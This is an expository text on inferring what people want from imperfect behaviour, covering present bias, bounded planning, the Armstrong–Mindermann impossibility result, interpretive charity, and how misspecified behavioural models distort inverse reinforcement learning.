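Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, ask whether an observer could tell short-sightedness from preference. They study a simple form of short-sightedness called *present bias*, in which a person multiplies all future payoffs by an extra factor, such as 0.8, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. In one of their examples, two people each have thirty days to pay a parking fine, and the hassle of paying varies from day to day. One person is patient. The other has a present-bias factor of 0.8 and a different distribution of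 daily hassle. On each day, their chances of paying, if they haven't already, differ by less than half a percentage point. On the last day, the chance is just above 73 per cent for both.

They prove that this problem arises for any record in which the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches. For any degree of present bias, including none, some distribution of daily costs and benefits reproduces the record exactly, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. The observer must therefore assume a distribution, and a wrong assumption can produce an estimate of bias where none exists. In another example, the person was perfectly patient and their payoffs were uniformly distributed. An analyst who knew the mean and variance but assumed a normal distribution would estimate a present-bias factor of 0.82. Assuming an extreme-value distribution would give 0.56. The extreme-value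 assumption is common because adding extreme-value noise to each option's value produces Boltzmann-rational choice.

This weakens the conclusion from Alice's nine days, because the range of 2 to 3 for R depended on knowing k and on the work taking exactly 1 unit of effort every day. Heidhues and Strack find that it helps to know how much the person would pay each day to be rid of the task, for instance by having someone else file their tax return at once. The value of waiting for an easier day falls quickly as the days run out, but the appeal of putting things off falls more slowly. In their example, five days of such answers gave almost no information about present bias, but twenty days were enough to estimate it closely if the analyst already knew the person's long-run discount factor.

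### Plans that run out too early

A person can also fail because they did not think far enough ahead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and then misses it. She presumably wanted neither outcome. She underestimated how long the paper would take, a common error called the *planning fallacy*. Random noise has no consistent direction, so an observer who assumes it cannot tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who knows that people usually underestimate can infer that she wanted to finish earlier.

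In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, the observer assumes that a person plans a few steps, acts, and plans again. Each round of planning has a random *search budget*, the number of situations the person considers before they stop. They search mainly in directions that look promising, based on a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal. When the budget runs out, they follow the partial plan to the last situation the search reached, and plan again when they get there or when something unexpected happens.

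This puts the randomness in the planning instead of in each action. Suppose the person who left home without their keys walks ten steps before turning back. If each step is as unlikely as Maya's right turn was at β = 3 when she wanted coffee, the Boltzmann model gives the walk a probability of about 6 in 100 trillion. If the person instead has a 5 per cent chance of not thinking ahead to the locked door, one oversight explains all ten steps, and the walk has a probability of about 5 per cent.

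The observer keeps a collection of imagined planners, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person's actions reach the end of it, and discards planners whose plans no longer match those actions. In a pilot study, eight people watched a figure take ten walks through a maze of locked doors, keys and gems. The observer's estimates of the figure's goal correlated with people's at 0.89. The correlation for a Boltzmann observer was 0.51, even though the researchers had helped it by concentrating its computation on the paths the figure was going to take. In one walk, the figure doubled back to fetch a second key that it needed for the blue gem. People switched their guess to the blue gem, but the Boltzmann observer still rated the yellow one as more likely, because it treats undoing an earlier step as a fairly likely accident.

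In a stronger test than agreement with onlookers, five people moved through the mazes themselves, so the researchers knew their goals. Three-quarters of the way through each walk, the bounded-planner model ranked the true goal first among three possible gems in 79 per cent of cases. In a second task, where people stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, the figure was 73 per cent.

### Three kinds of mistake

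Alanqary and colleagues added slips of action and confused goals to the bounded planner. In the gem maze, where goals were too simple to confuse, the model's judgements had a correlation of 0.87 with those of 18 people across 16 animations, including the one in which the figure locked itself out of reaching the red gem. The model assumes a planner that estimates distance as though the doors were not there, so a short search leads it to use its only key on the first door. The Boltzmann model assumes that anyone who wanted the red gem would have foreseen the second door, so it treats using the key on the first as evidence of a different goal.

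The Boltzmann model matched people's judgements in the maze best with β at 0.125, the lowest value the researchers tried. At that setting, with a penalty of 1 per step, the model gives a person about a 44 per cent chance of taking a wrong turn that adds two steps. As with Baker and colleagues' fixed-goal model, a low β compensated for something the model could not represent, in this case a bad plan.

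For the lettered blocks, the full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with the judgements of 27 people. In one animation, the figure was trying to spell "pear" and stacked "paer" instead. People recognised the intended word at once, but the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which took fewer moves to reach from that stack.

Simpler models sometimes did as well or better. In the maze, models that allowed only for slips of action matched people's judgements slightly better when slips were the only mistakes. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model also performed well when plans were bad, probably because the figure had to undo only one or two moves. Modelling the planning therefore helps most when a bad plan lasts a long time or cannot be undone. Participants did not need to diagnose a mistake to infer the goal. They correctly identified slips of action in the block animations only 20 per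 cent of the time.

An observer still needs to know how far ahead a particular person plans, because a failed walk by a chess player means something different from the same walk by a toddler. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* estimates each person's planning budget along with their goals. Both maze models were also limited to a short list of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a system for teaching robots from a few demonstrations, removes the list by writing each possible goal as a small computer program. It then tests each program against a bounded planner that can make mistakes in both the order of its tasks and the movements it uses to carry them out.

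### What a known bias gives away

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can reveal more about what they want than an unbiased one, provided the observer knows the bias. They simulated people with various biases, including optimism, short planning horizons and an exaggerated sense of control, by altering the equation that gives the value of each action.

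Suppose Maya chooses between coffee and tea every morning and likes coffee more. If she is perfectly rational, she always chooses coffee, whether it is worth slightly more to her or a hundred times more. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and chooses coffee 73 per cent of the time, the observer can work out that coffee is worth 1 more, because how often she chooses tea depends on the size of the difference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments a perfectly rational person's behaviour carries no information about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's identifies it completely.

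Short-sightedness can help in the same way. In their driving simulation, drivers who looked far enough ahead all merged into the next lane, however much they valued speed. Short-sighted drivers who valued speed highly tried to overtake by going off the road, while the other short-sighted drivers merged. The observer assigned probabilities to four possible reward functions, and the researchers scored it by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true one. Giving all four equal probability would score 1.39. The observer scored 1.38 after watching the far-sighted drivers, so it had learned essentially nothing. After watching the most short-sighted drivers it scored 0.69, about the same as if it had narrowed the four possibilities down to two.

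The effect also appeared outside driving, in 20 small random environments. Every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a rational person. This comparison favours the biases, because the researchers picked the best strength of each, and many other strengths made inference harder. A related result does not depend on this choice. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that people's yes-or-no decisions reveal their priorities more easily when the right answer is uncertain. For example, Maya will take an umbrella in a downpour and leave it at home under a clear sky whatever her tastes, but her choice when there is a 40 per cent chance of rain shows how much she minds getting wet.

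This reverses if the observer assumes the wrong bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed Boltzmann noise but the person had a different bias, its conclusions could be worse than its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because they could not see as far as a large one. The Boltzmann observer inferred that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one.

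The observer may not need to know the bias exactly. In many of the simulations, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, such as steep discounting when the person looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. But learning more about what a person wants than a rational person's actions would reveal still requires a precise model of the bias. The simulated people also had one bias each, chosen by the researchers, whereas a real person who orders a takeaway may be impatient, optimistic about next week's budget and bad at planning at once.

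### People who are still learning what they like

Every method so far treats the person's way of choosing as fixed, except that their goal may change. Someone who has just moved to a new city will try cafés they turn out to dislike, and those visits are neither slips nor signs of preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person from seeing their choices but not how much they enjoyed each one.

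The weakest assumption considered is that the person is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that the average value they lose per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then learn the best option by guessing that it is whatever the person chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total value lost by following these guesses is at most 1 more than the bound on the person's own total loss.

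But no method is guaranteed to learn anything else about the rewards. Suppose Maya tries coffee on her first morning in the new city and orders it every morning after that. She has no regret if coffee is worth 1 and every other drink is worth nothing, or if all the drinks are equally good. No estimate can be close to both reward functions, so the observer's total error under at least one of them grows in proportion to the number of mornings. An assistant in this position would know to bring her coffee, but wouldn't know which drink to bring if the coffee ran out.

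The second assumption is that the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimate of each option's value, and that these estimates approach the true values. The observer can then learn the whole reward function, up to an added constant, by taking the logarithm of the share of choices that went to each option and dividing it by β. If the person's total estimation error after t choices grows no faster than the square root of t, the observer's total error also grows at about that rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, so its average error per choice shrinks towards zero.

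Suppose coffee is worth 1 more than tea to Maya and β is 1. For her first 20 mornings she doesn't know which is better and chooses each half the time, and after that she knows. The observer's estimate of the difference would be about 0.78 after 100 mornings and 0.98 after 1,000, because the early mornings still count but make up a smaller share of the total.

The guarantee requires the observer to know β, and it becomes very loose if the person hardly ever chooses one of the options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some other algorithm can match the person's eventual choice probabilities without this looseness. They also point out that Boltzmann rationality does not model exploration. If Maya orders oolong once because she has never tried it, the observer will treat the order as evidence that she likes oolong, even if she left most of the cup.

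## Can behaviour alone settle whether a person erred or wanted something else?

An observer who knows exactly how a person goes wrong can learn a lot from their mistakes. Suppose instead that the assistant knows nothing about Maya's biases but has watched her long enough to predict everything she will do, including that she always turns right at the study door. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a complete record of her behaviour doesn't settle whether she wants to turn right or keeps making the same mistake.

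### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair of things that an observer cannot see. One is the reward function R. The other is the *planner* p, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes everything that comes between wanting and doing, such as false beliefs, short-sightedness and habit. A pair is *compatible* with an observed policy π if

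$$p(R)=\pi$$

In this argument, the observer knows the person's whole policy, which is what the person would do in every possible situation, and has an accurate description of the environment. A situation can include everything that has happened to the person so far, so the policy also covers behaviour that depends on memory.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. One such planner ignores R and always returns π. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any reward function, however much behaviour they have seen.

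Here are four pairs compatible with Maya's right turns. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three *degenerate*.

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about Maya | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: turns right whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and turns right automatically. | Nothing helps or harms her. |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for right, 0 for left | She enjoys turning right for its own sake. | Keep the way to the right clear. |
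| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for right, 0 for left | She hates turning right and always does what she hates most. | Block the way to the right. |
| Forgetful: goes where she thinks her mug is | 10 for coffee | She wants coffee and keeps looking by the front door. | Tell her the mug is in the kitchen. |

All four pairs assign a probability of 1 to a right turn every morning, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. Watching Maya in a different house would not help either, because the greedy pair, for instance, can assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does there.

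This problem is deeper than the older one, which is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an observer who knows the environment, the discount factor and the right behavioural model, a form of Boltzmann-rational choice. The observer can then infer the reward up to a *potential*, an amount attached to each state that does not change how the actions available there compare. They would know how much better a right turn is for Maya than a left turn, whereas an observer who does not know her planner cannot tell which turn is better for her.

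Armstrong and Mindermann connect the theorem to David Hume's claim that facts about what is do not imply any conclusion about what ought to be. To infer Maya's reward function from her behaviour, the observer needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as rational or valuable that the observer cannot learn by watching her.

### Half of the worst possible loss

An assistant might still hope to find a policy that is fairly safe whatever Maya wants. A result by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, limits that hope. They studied an agent that sees only a corrupted version of its reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to an observer that sees only behaviour. Regret is again the value lost by not following the best policy. For every policy π that the assistant might follow,

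$$\max_{R}\text{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\geq\;\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',R}\text{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

For some reward function, the assistant's regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. If every morning is worth between 0 and 1, the reversed reward is 1 minus the original. A policy that earns G a morning under the original reward therefore earns 1 − G under the reverse. If M and m are the most and least any policy can earn under the original, its regret is M − G under the original and (1 − m) − (1 − G), or G − m, under the reverse. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

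Suppose the assistant has time to either start the kettle or unlock the front door before Maya leaves the study, and the right choice is worth 1 to her. If it always starts the kettle, it loses nothing if she wants coffee but 1 every morning if she wants to go out. If it alternates, it loses an average of 1/2 a morning whichever she wants. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the half-loss result to any sufficiently varied set of candidate rewards, and gives a similar two-state example in which alternating is also the best policy.

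The bound applies only to the worst case. An assistant that thought the reversed reward very improbable would expect to do much better than the bound. But it would need a reason to think so, and Maya's behaviour doesn't provide one.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists usually dismiss far-fetched explanations because they are needlessly complicated. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over this theory. But general relativity is simpler, and choosing the wrong theory would do no harm because both make the same predictions.

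An assistant that infers the wrong preferences can do a great deal of harm, because it acts on them. A commenter on the post gives two explanations that fit the same person, who drinks coffee and avoids heroin. In one, they drink coffee by mistake, since they would rather not need it. In the other, they avoid heroin by mistake, since they would want it if they tried it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. They measure how complex a pair is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

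First, no compatible pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than the policy itself, because a program for the pair needs only one more instruction, applying the planner to the reward, to produce the policy.

Second, a few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair. The greedy pair needs only "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else" and "choose the highest reward". The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the minimum length.

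Third, reversing a pair adds very little. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that flips the sign of its reward function and then plans as p does. If the true pair is (p, R), then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour from the opposite reward, and its program needs only two more minus signs.

The effect of being "only slightly longer" depends on the number of extra digits. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra binary digit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the two minus signs took ten digits, the original pair would be about a thousand times as probable as its reverse, enough to favour it clearly. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference where the paper appeared, objected that the added length could be large and asked for an upper limit. The published version gives no limit, but requires a programming language in which the extra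 steps are short, for some intuitive standard of "short".

A thousand-to-one advantage would not protect the sensible pair from the degenerate ones if its description were thousands of digits longer than theirs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is much longer, but they do not prove it. A sensible account of a person has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to settle what counts as a bias, and views on that vary between cultures, within them, and from one occasion to the next. Finally, nobody has found a simple rule for getting from behaviour to preferences, despite a very long search. This is weak evidence, since some simple rules have taken centuries to find.

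The conjecture matters less than it seems to, because simplicity is a poor guide to the sensible pair either way. If the conjecture is true, simplicity favours the wrong pairs, and if it is false, the sensible pair is still only about as short as the degenerate ones.

The choice of programming language matters more. Someone could design a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single character "0", and in that language the result fails. The lengths of a pair's shortest programs in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is an open question. This is a gap in the proof, but it doesn't help the assistant's designer, who would need to know Maya's true goals and biases already to build a language with a very short program for them.

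Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that penalise slow programs, and found that the degenerate pairs still do well, as long as planners can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but not mixtures of them.

### Why better prediction does not help

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. In what he called the *easy goal inference problem*, we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered the problem wide open, even for simple decisions in a toy world.

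His reason is that machine learning improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, and a perfectly accurate model of Maya would only let a machine imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine also needs a model of her mistakes, to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should correct. Christiano therefore calls the model of her mistakes "the main affair". Accuracy cannot guide the choice of such a model, because the forgetful pair and the greedy pair predict Maya equally well.

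Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another. Rawat and Rust describe a large example, in which Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. We can safely assume that most drivers want to reach their destination and avoid traffic. Christiano doubts that any assumption so simple would work for designing a city or running a company.

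### How people manage it

People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, which looks like a counterexample to the theorem. For example, if Maya reached the front door holding an empty mug and said "oh", most onlookers would conclude she had taken a wrong turn.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too. If people reach the same conclusions from behaviour that fits every reward function, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from the behaviour. The reply seems right, and it is encouraging because an assistant could learn those assumptions from people's judgements of one another. Its designer would then be making the normative assumption that people's shared judgements about mistakes are correct. That is reasonable for wrong turns and empty mugs, but less so where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which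 Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

### Charity as a condition of interpretation

Donald Davidson approached the problem through the philosophy of language. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he considered an interpreter who does not understand a speaker's language. The interpreter cannot know the speaker's beliefs in detail beforehand, so they have to work out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together. To make this possible, the interpreter follows Davidson's *principle of charity* and looks for a reading on which the speaker is consistent, mostly right and, in Davidson's words, "a lover of the good".

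Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave his interpreter far more than behaviour. They know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charge of each particle and how he would have moved in other circumstances. Lewis asked how those facts fix what Karl believes, desires and means, and thought that the interpreter would still need general principles about persons. Two of them bear directly on Maya:

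- The *Rationalization Principle* requires that Karl's supposed beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. More exactly, his action should have the highest expected utility of those available, or tie for it.
- Lewis's version of the *Principle of Charity* requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, by the interpreter's own standards, with allowances for his evidence and upbringing. He may have learned to like raw eel.

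The Rationalization Principle rules out the anti-greedy Maya, who always does what she values least. It allows the greedy Maya, who has a good reason to turn right. The exact version also allows the indifferent Maya, because she values all her options equally. Only charity counts against these two, since hardly anyone in Maya's place would value right turns for their own sake or want nothing at all. The forgetful Maya satisfies both principles if something in her past explains her mistake about the mug.

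Lewis thought these principles help to define the words "belief" and "desire", so he would not have called them assumptions about Maya. In his view, states that badly violated them would not be desires at all, so the anti-greedy pair would not be a rival theory of what Maya wants. He may be right about the word "desire", but the assistant's designer still has to put the principles into the program, because the program cannot learn them from a record of her movements.

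Charitable interpretation also depends on the interpreter. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* points out that three people with different desires and beliefs would each interpret the same person charitably and reach different conclusions. Lewis held that if someone proved that all the known principles together allowed two perfect but different interpretations, this would only show that a principle was missing. He called this a credo and gave no argument that the missing principles exist.

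Other philosophers reject charity altogether. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if interpretation required us to find people mostly right, nobody could seriously worry that they were wrong about the external world, yet people do. This objection concerns beliefs, and even if it succeeds, the assistant still needs another assumption to replace charity.

### Learning the biases from data

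If no one can list all of a person's biases in advance, perhaps a machine can learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 mazes. Seven squares in each maze carried a reward or a penalty. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, prone to temptation, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise, which made twelve in all.

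The researchers used a neural network as the planner, which took in a maze and its rewards and returned a policy. Once the network was trained, they could also use it to search for the rewards that would produce an observed policy.

Their first assumption was that a person plans in the same way in similar mazes. This is not enough, because someone who always maximises R is indistinguishable from someone who always minimises −R. They therefore tried two algorithms, each of which added something to this assumption. The first received the true rewards for 7,000 mazes, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second received no true rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the biased behaviour.

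The researchers scored each algorithm by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

| What the algorithm assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Same planner throughout, true rewards known in some mazes | 89.5% |
| Same planner throughout, close to optimal | 86.4% |
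| Same planner throughout, and nothing more | 2.6% |

The last row comes from running the second algorithm without its initial training on a perfect planner. The rewards it inferred were almost worthless, yet it predicted the optimal person's actions better than any other version when the walls moved. It got 72 per cent of them right, against 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal. This illustrates Christiano's point, since the version that predicted behaviour most accurately was nearly the worst at inferring what the person wanted.

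Shah and colleagues were cautious about the higher scores. When they replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the score for the optimal person rose from about 87 to 98 per cent. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this for people who acted without noise, whatever their bias. With noise, the exact planner scored as low as 9 per cent, and learning the bias usually scored much higher.

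Both successful algorithms contain a normative assumption. One needs somebody to state what the person wanted in the first 7,000 mazes. An assistant could use the mornings when Maya asked for coffee as this kind of data, if it assumes that she wanted what she asked for. The other algorithm assumes that people mostly do what is good for them, which would be a poor assumption about someone who has spent years trying to give up smoking. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, and they did not test the algorithms on real people.

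### Bounding the mistakes instead of modelling them

An observer may not need to know how someone errs if it knows how much they lose by it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) define the *feasible reward set* as all the reward functions under which a person's behaviour falls short of the best by no more than a declared amount ε. With several people, the observer keeps only the reward functions that satisfy everyone's limit.

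Suppose a right turn is worth r to both Maya and her brother, and a left turn 1 − r, with r between 0 and 1. Maya always turns right, and the designer assumes she loses at most 0.2 by doing so. When left is better, her loss is (1 − r) − r, so r must be at least 0.4. If her brother always turns left under the same limit, r can be at most 0.6. Their behaviour together therefore places r between 0.4 and 0.6, even though one of them is always taking the worse turn unless r is exactly 0.5.

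The limit excludes the anti-greedy Maya (r = 0) but not the indifferent Maya (r = 0.5). Kim and colleagues recognise that the limit never excludes flat rewards like hers, and they choose the remaining reward that most separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be worse.

Adding people provably never enlarges the feasible set of rewards, and it can shrink the set towards the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if nobody in the data behaves nearly that well. The second result needs people whose mistakes cover different parts of the task, and limits close to their actual losses. In one test, simulated people crossed a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each knew only one of them. Under the reward inferred from one person, the truly best behaviour scored 0.39 below the optimum. With 20 people, the gap was 0.04. With a standard method that assumes noisy rationality,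 the gap barely narrowed, from 0.56 to 0.55.

The same approach worked when the researchers trained a small language model on arithmetic from five simulated demonstrators, each able to use only one of five tools. The trained model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 32 per cent for the standard method.

The normative assumption here is ε. The claim that Maya loses at most 0.2 by turning right is about what is good for her, and no amount of watching her turn right can confirm it. The method also assumes that everyone in the data shares one reward function, so it would misread a brother who prefers the kitchen. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance, but somebody still has to judge what good performance is.

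### Speech, regret and brain data

Asking Maya whether she made a mistake formally changes nothing, because answering is an action and the policy already includes it. The indifferent planner produces the words "I meant to go left" as automatically as it produces the right turn. Her answer becomes evidence once the observer assumes that people usually know what they want and say so truthfully. Lewis made truthfulness a separate principle for interpreting language.

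That assumption is much more plausible than most, but it has exceptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in which people overlooked their own biases. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the alternative. If a person's statements conflict, an assistant that takes each one as final would still have to decide which to accept.

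Signs of regret, in the everyday sense, are also behaviour that has to be interpreted. If Maya sighs at the front door and turns back, the sigh points to a mistake only if her later feelings are a better guide to what she wants than her earlier choice. After a wrong turn, they usually are. When someone drinks a third glass of wine and regrets it the next morning, it is harder to say whether the choice or the regret better reflects what they want.

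Brain data are different because the theorem covers only behaviour, and two people could behave identically for different internal reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from her cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, we could tell which by reading its code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below a half.

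Reading the program this way assumes that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. Brain activity has no such labels, so a neuroscientist would have to decide which activity represents a goal, which represents a belief, and which is interference from habit. To check those decisions against known cases, they would need another way to find out what the person's goal was.

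## How wrong is the inferred goal when the behavioural model is wrong?

The assistant cannot tell from behaviour alone how Maya goes wrong, so it has to assume a behavioural model, and no simple model describes a real person exactly. Some errors in the model leave the inferred goal unchanged, but others that are almost too small to detect can reverse it.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. If a system infers that the person enjoys boring tasks, it will predict 99 per cent of their actions. One that infers the real goal could predict all of them, but a few small mistakes about how the person works towards it would bring its accuracy below 99 per cent.

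The same can happen when the models assign probabilities to actions. Suppose the "enjoys dull work" model gives dull work a probability of 0.99 every day. A record of 99 days of dull work and one day of something else then has a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or 0.0037. If the model with the right goal gives each day's action a probability of 0.95, the record has a probability of 0.0059, and the evidence favours the right goal. If it gives each day's action a probability of 0.94, the record has a probability of 0.0021, and the evidence favours the conclusion that the person enjoys dull work.

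Real records may leave out day 100. Steinhardt and Evans note that an internet company might log a student reading course notes but not taking the exam. They suggest judging a model mainly by the predictions most closely tied to the goal. They also consider the objection that a system that understood the exam would predict the student's studying in more detail, and so would still outperform one that didn't. They find this reasonable, but reply that language researchers once wrongly expected models based on sentence structure to predict the next word better than models that ignored it. This example shows that a crude model can predict better than one closer to the real mechanism, but not how often this would happen when inferring people's goals.

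One model can even predict a person's actions better than another but infer her goals worse from the same data. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a nine-item example that fits Maya's corridor. On the three mornings she wants coffee, she turns left twice and stops to read her phone once. On the six mornings she wants a walk, she turns right four times and stops twice. Models A and B both correctly assign a probability of one-third to her stopping when she wants coffee. When she wants a walk, A correctly assigns one-third again, but B assigns two-thirds. The nine actions are four times as probable under A as under B, so A predicts better.

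Only the stops leave Maya's goal ambiguous. If the goals are equally likely beforehand, A gives each one a probability of 1/2 after a stop, while B gives a walk a probability of 2/3. Multiplying the probabilities of her true goals over the nine mornings gives 0.125 under A and 0.148 under B.

With even priors, B does better than A because its error offsets the error in the priors. Maya wanted a walk on six of the nine mornings, so even priors were wrong. With a prior of 2/3 for a walk, A does better, scoring 0.148 to B's 0.128. Correcting one part of a model can therefore make its conclusions worse while another part is still wrong.

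### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors each of the three standard behavioural models can absorb. They treat a behavioural model as a function from reward functions to policies. Let f be the model the assistant assumes, g the way Maya really behaves, and R* her true reward function. With unlimited data, the assistant settles on some reward function R_H that satisfies

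$$f(R_H)=g(R^*)$$

The model f *tolerates* g if every such R_H is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. The definition also requires that f would yield a reward equivalent to R* if f were correct, and that f can produce every policy g can.

Skalse and Abate use two kinds of equivalence between reward functions. The weaker kind requires only that they have the same optimal policies, while the stronger requires that they rank all policies in the same order. The stronger kind matters if the assistant can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by a positive scale factor, potential shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the action's expected reward unchanged.

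| Assumed model | Still finds the best policies if | Still ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Maya takes every action sometimes, and the best actions most often | Only β is wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description known | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

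Suppose coffee is worth 10 to Maya, tea 9 and juice nothing. She takes coffee 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. An assistant that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will correctly infer that coffee is best, but also that tea and juice are equally good. An assistant that assumes she chooses optimally will conclude that all three are equally good, because she sometimes takes each one.

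The Boltzmann model allows for a wide range of mistakes, but not for a person whose most frequent action is a mistake. If Maya keeps looking for her mug by the front door, the model will infer that she wants to be at the front door.

An error in β rescales the inferred rewards without changing their ranking. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to treat a demonstrator with an unexpected β as one with a slightly different reward function. It proves that the inferred reward then works in new environments about as well as that slightly different one would. But an assistant deciding how much trouble to take on Maya's behalf must estimate the strength of her preferences as well as their order, and a wrong β makes it misjudge their strength.

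### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

Each of the three models also needs a discount factor and a description of what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the models tolerates any error in either, but they presumed that a small error would still give roughly the right optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they showed that a small error may not give even roughly the right optimal policies.

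Their example has three states, which we can call the study, the kitchen and the front door. From the study, Maya can go straight to the door, which is worth 1 to her, or go first to the kitchen, which leads only to the door. Her discount factor is 0.91 per step, but the assistant assumes it is 0.90.

| | Reward for entering the kitchen | Reward for going on to the door | Value of this route at 0.90 | Value of this route at 0.91 |
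|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's true reward | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| A reward the assistant might infer | 90.02 | −98 | 1.82 | 0.84 |

Maya discounts at 0.91, so she acts as though the kitchen route is worth 1.82. The reward in the bottom row also makes the route worth 1.82 when the assistant calculates at 0.90, so it predicts her behaviour perfectly. But at her real discount factor, that reward makes the kitchen route worth only 0.84, less than going straight to the door. The large numbers in the reward cancel only at 0.90. If they were larger still, a much smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

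If the assistant kept using a discount factor of 0.90 in this corridor, it would still choose the kitchen route, because the inferred reward reproduces what Maya does. But in a house where she could stop in the kitchen, the assistant would use the same reward and try to keep her there. This failure is serious because the main reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour is to use it in new situations. A designer cannot simply look up the right discount factor, because published estimates for people vary fairly widely.

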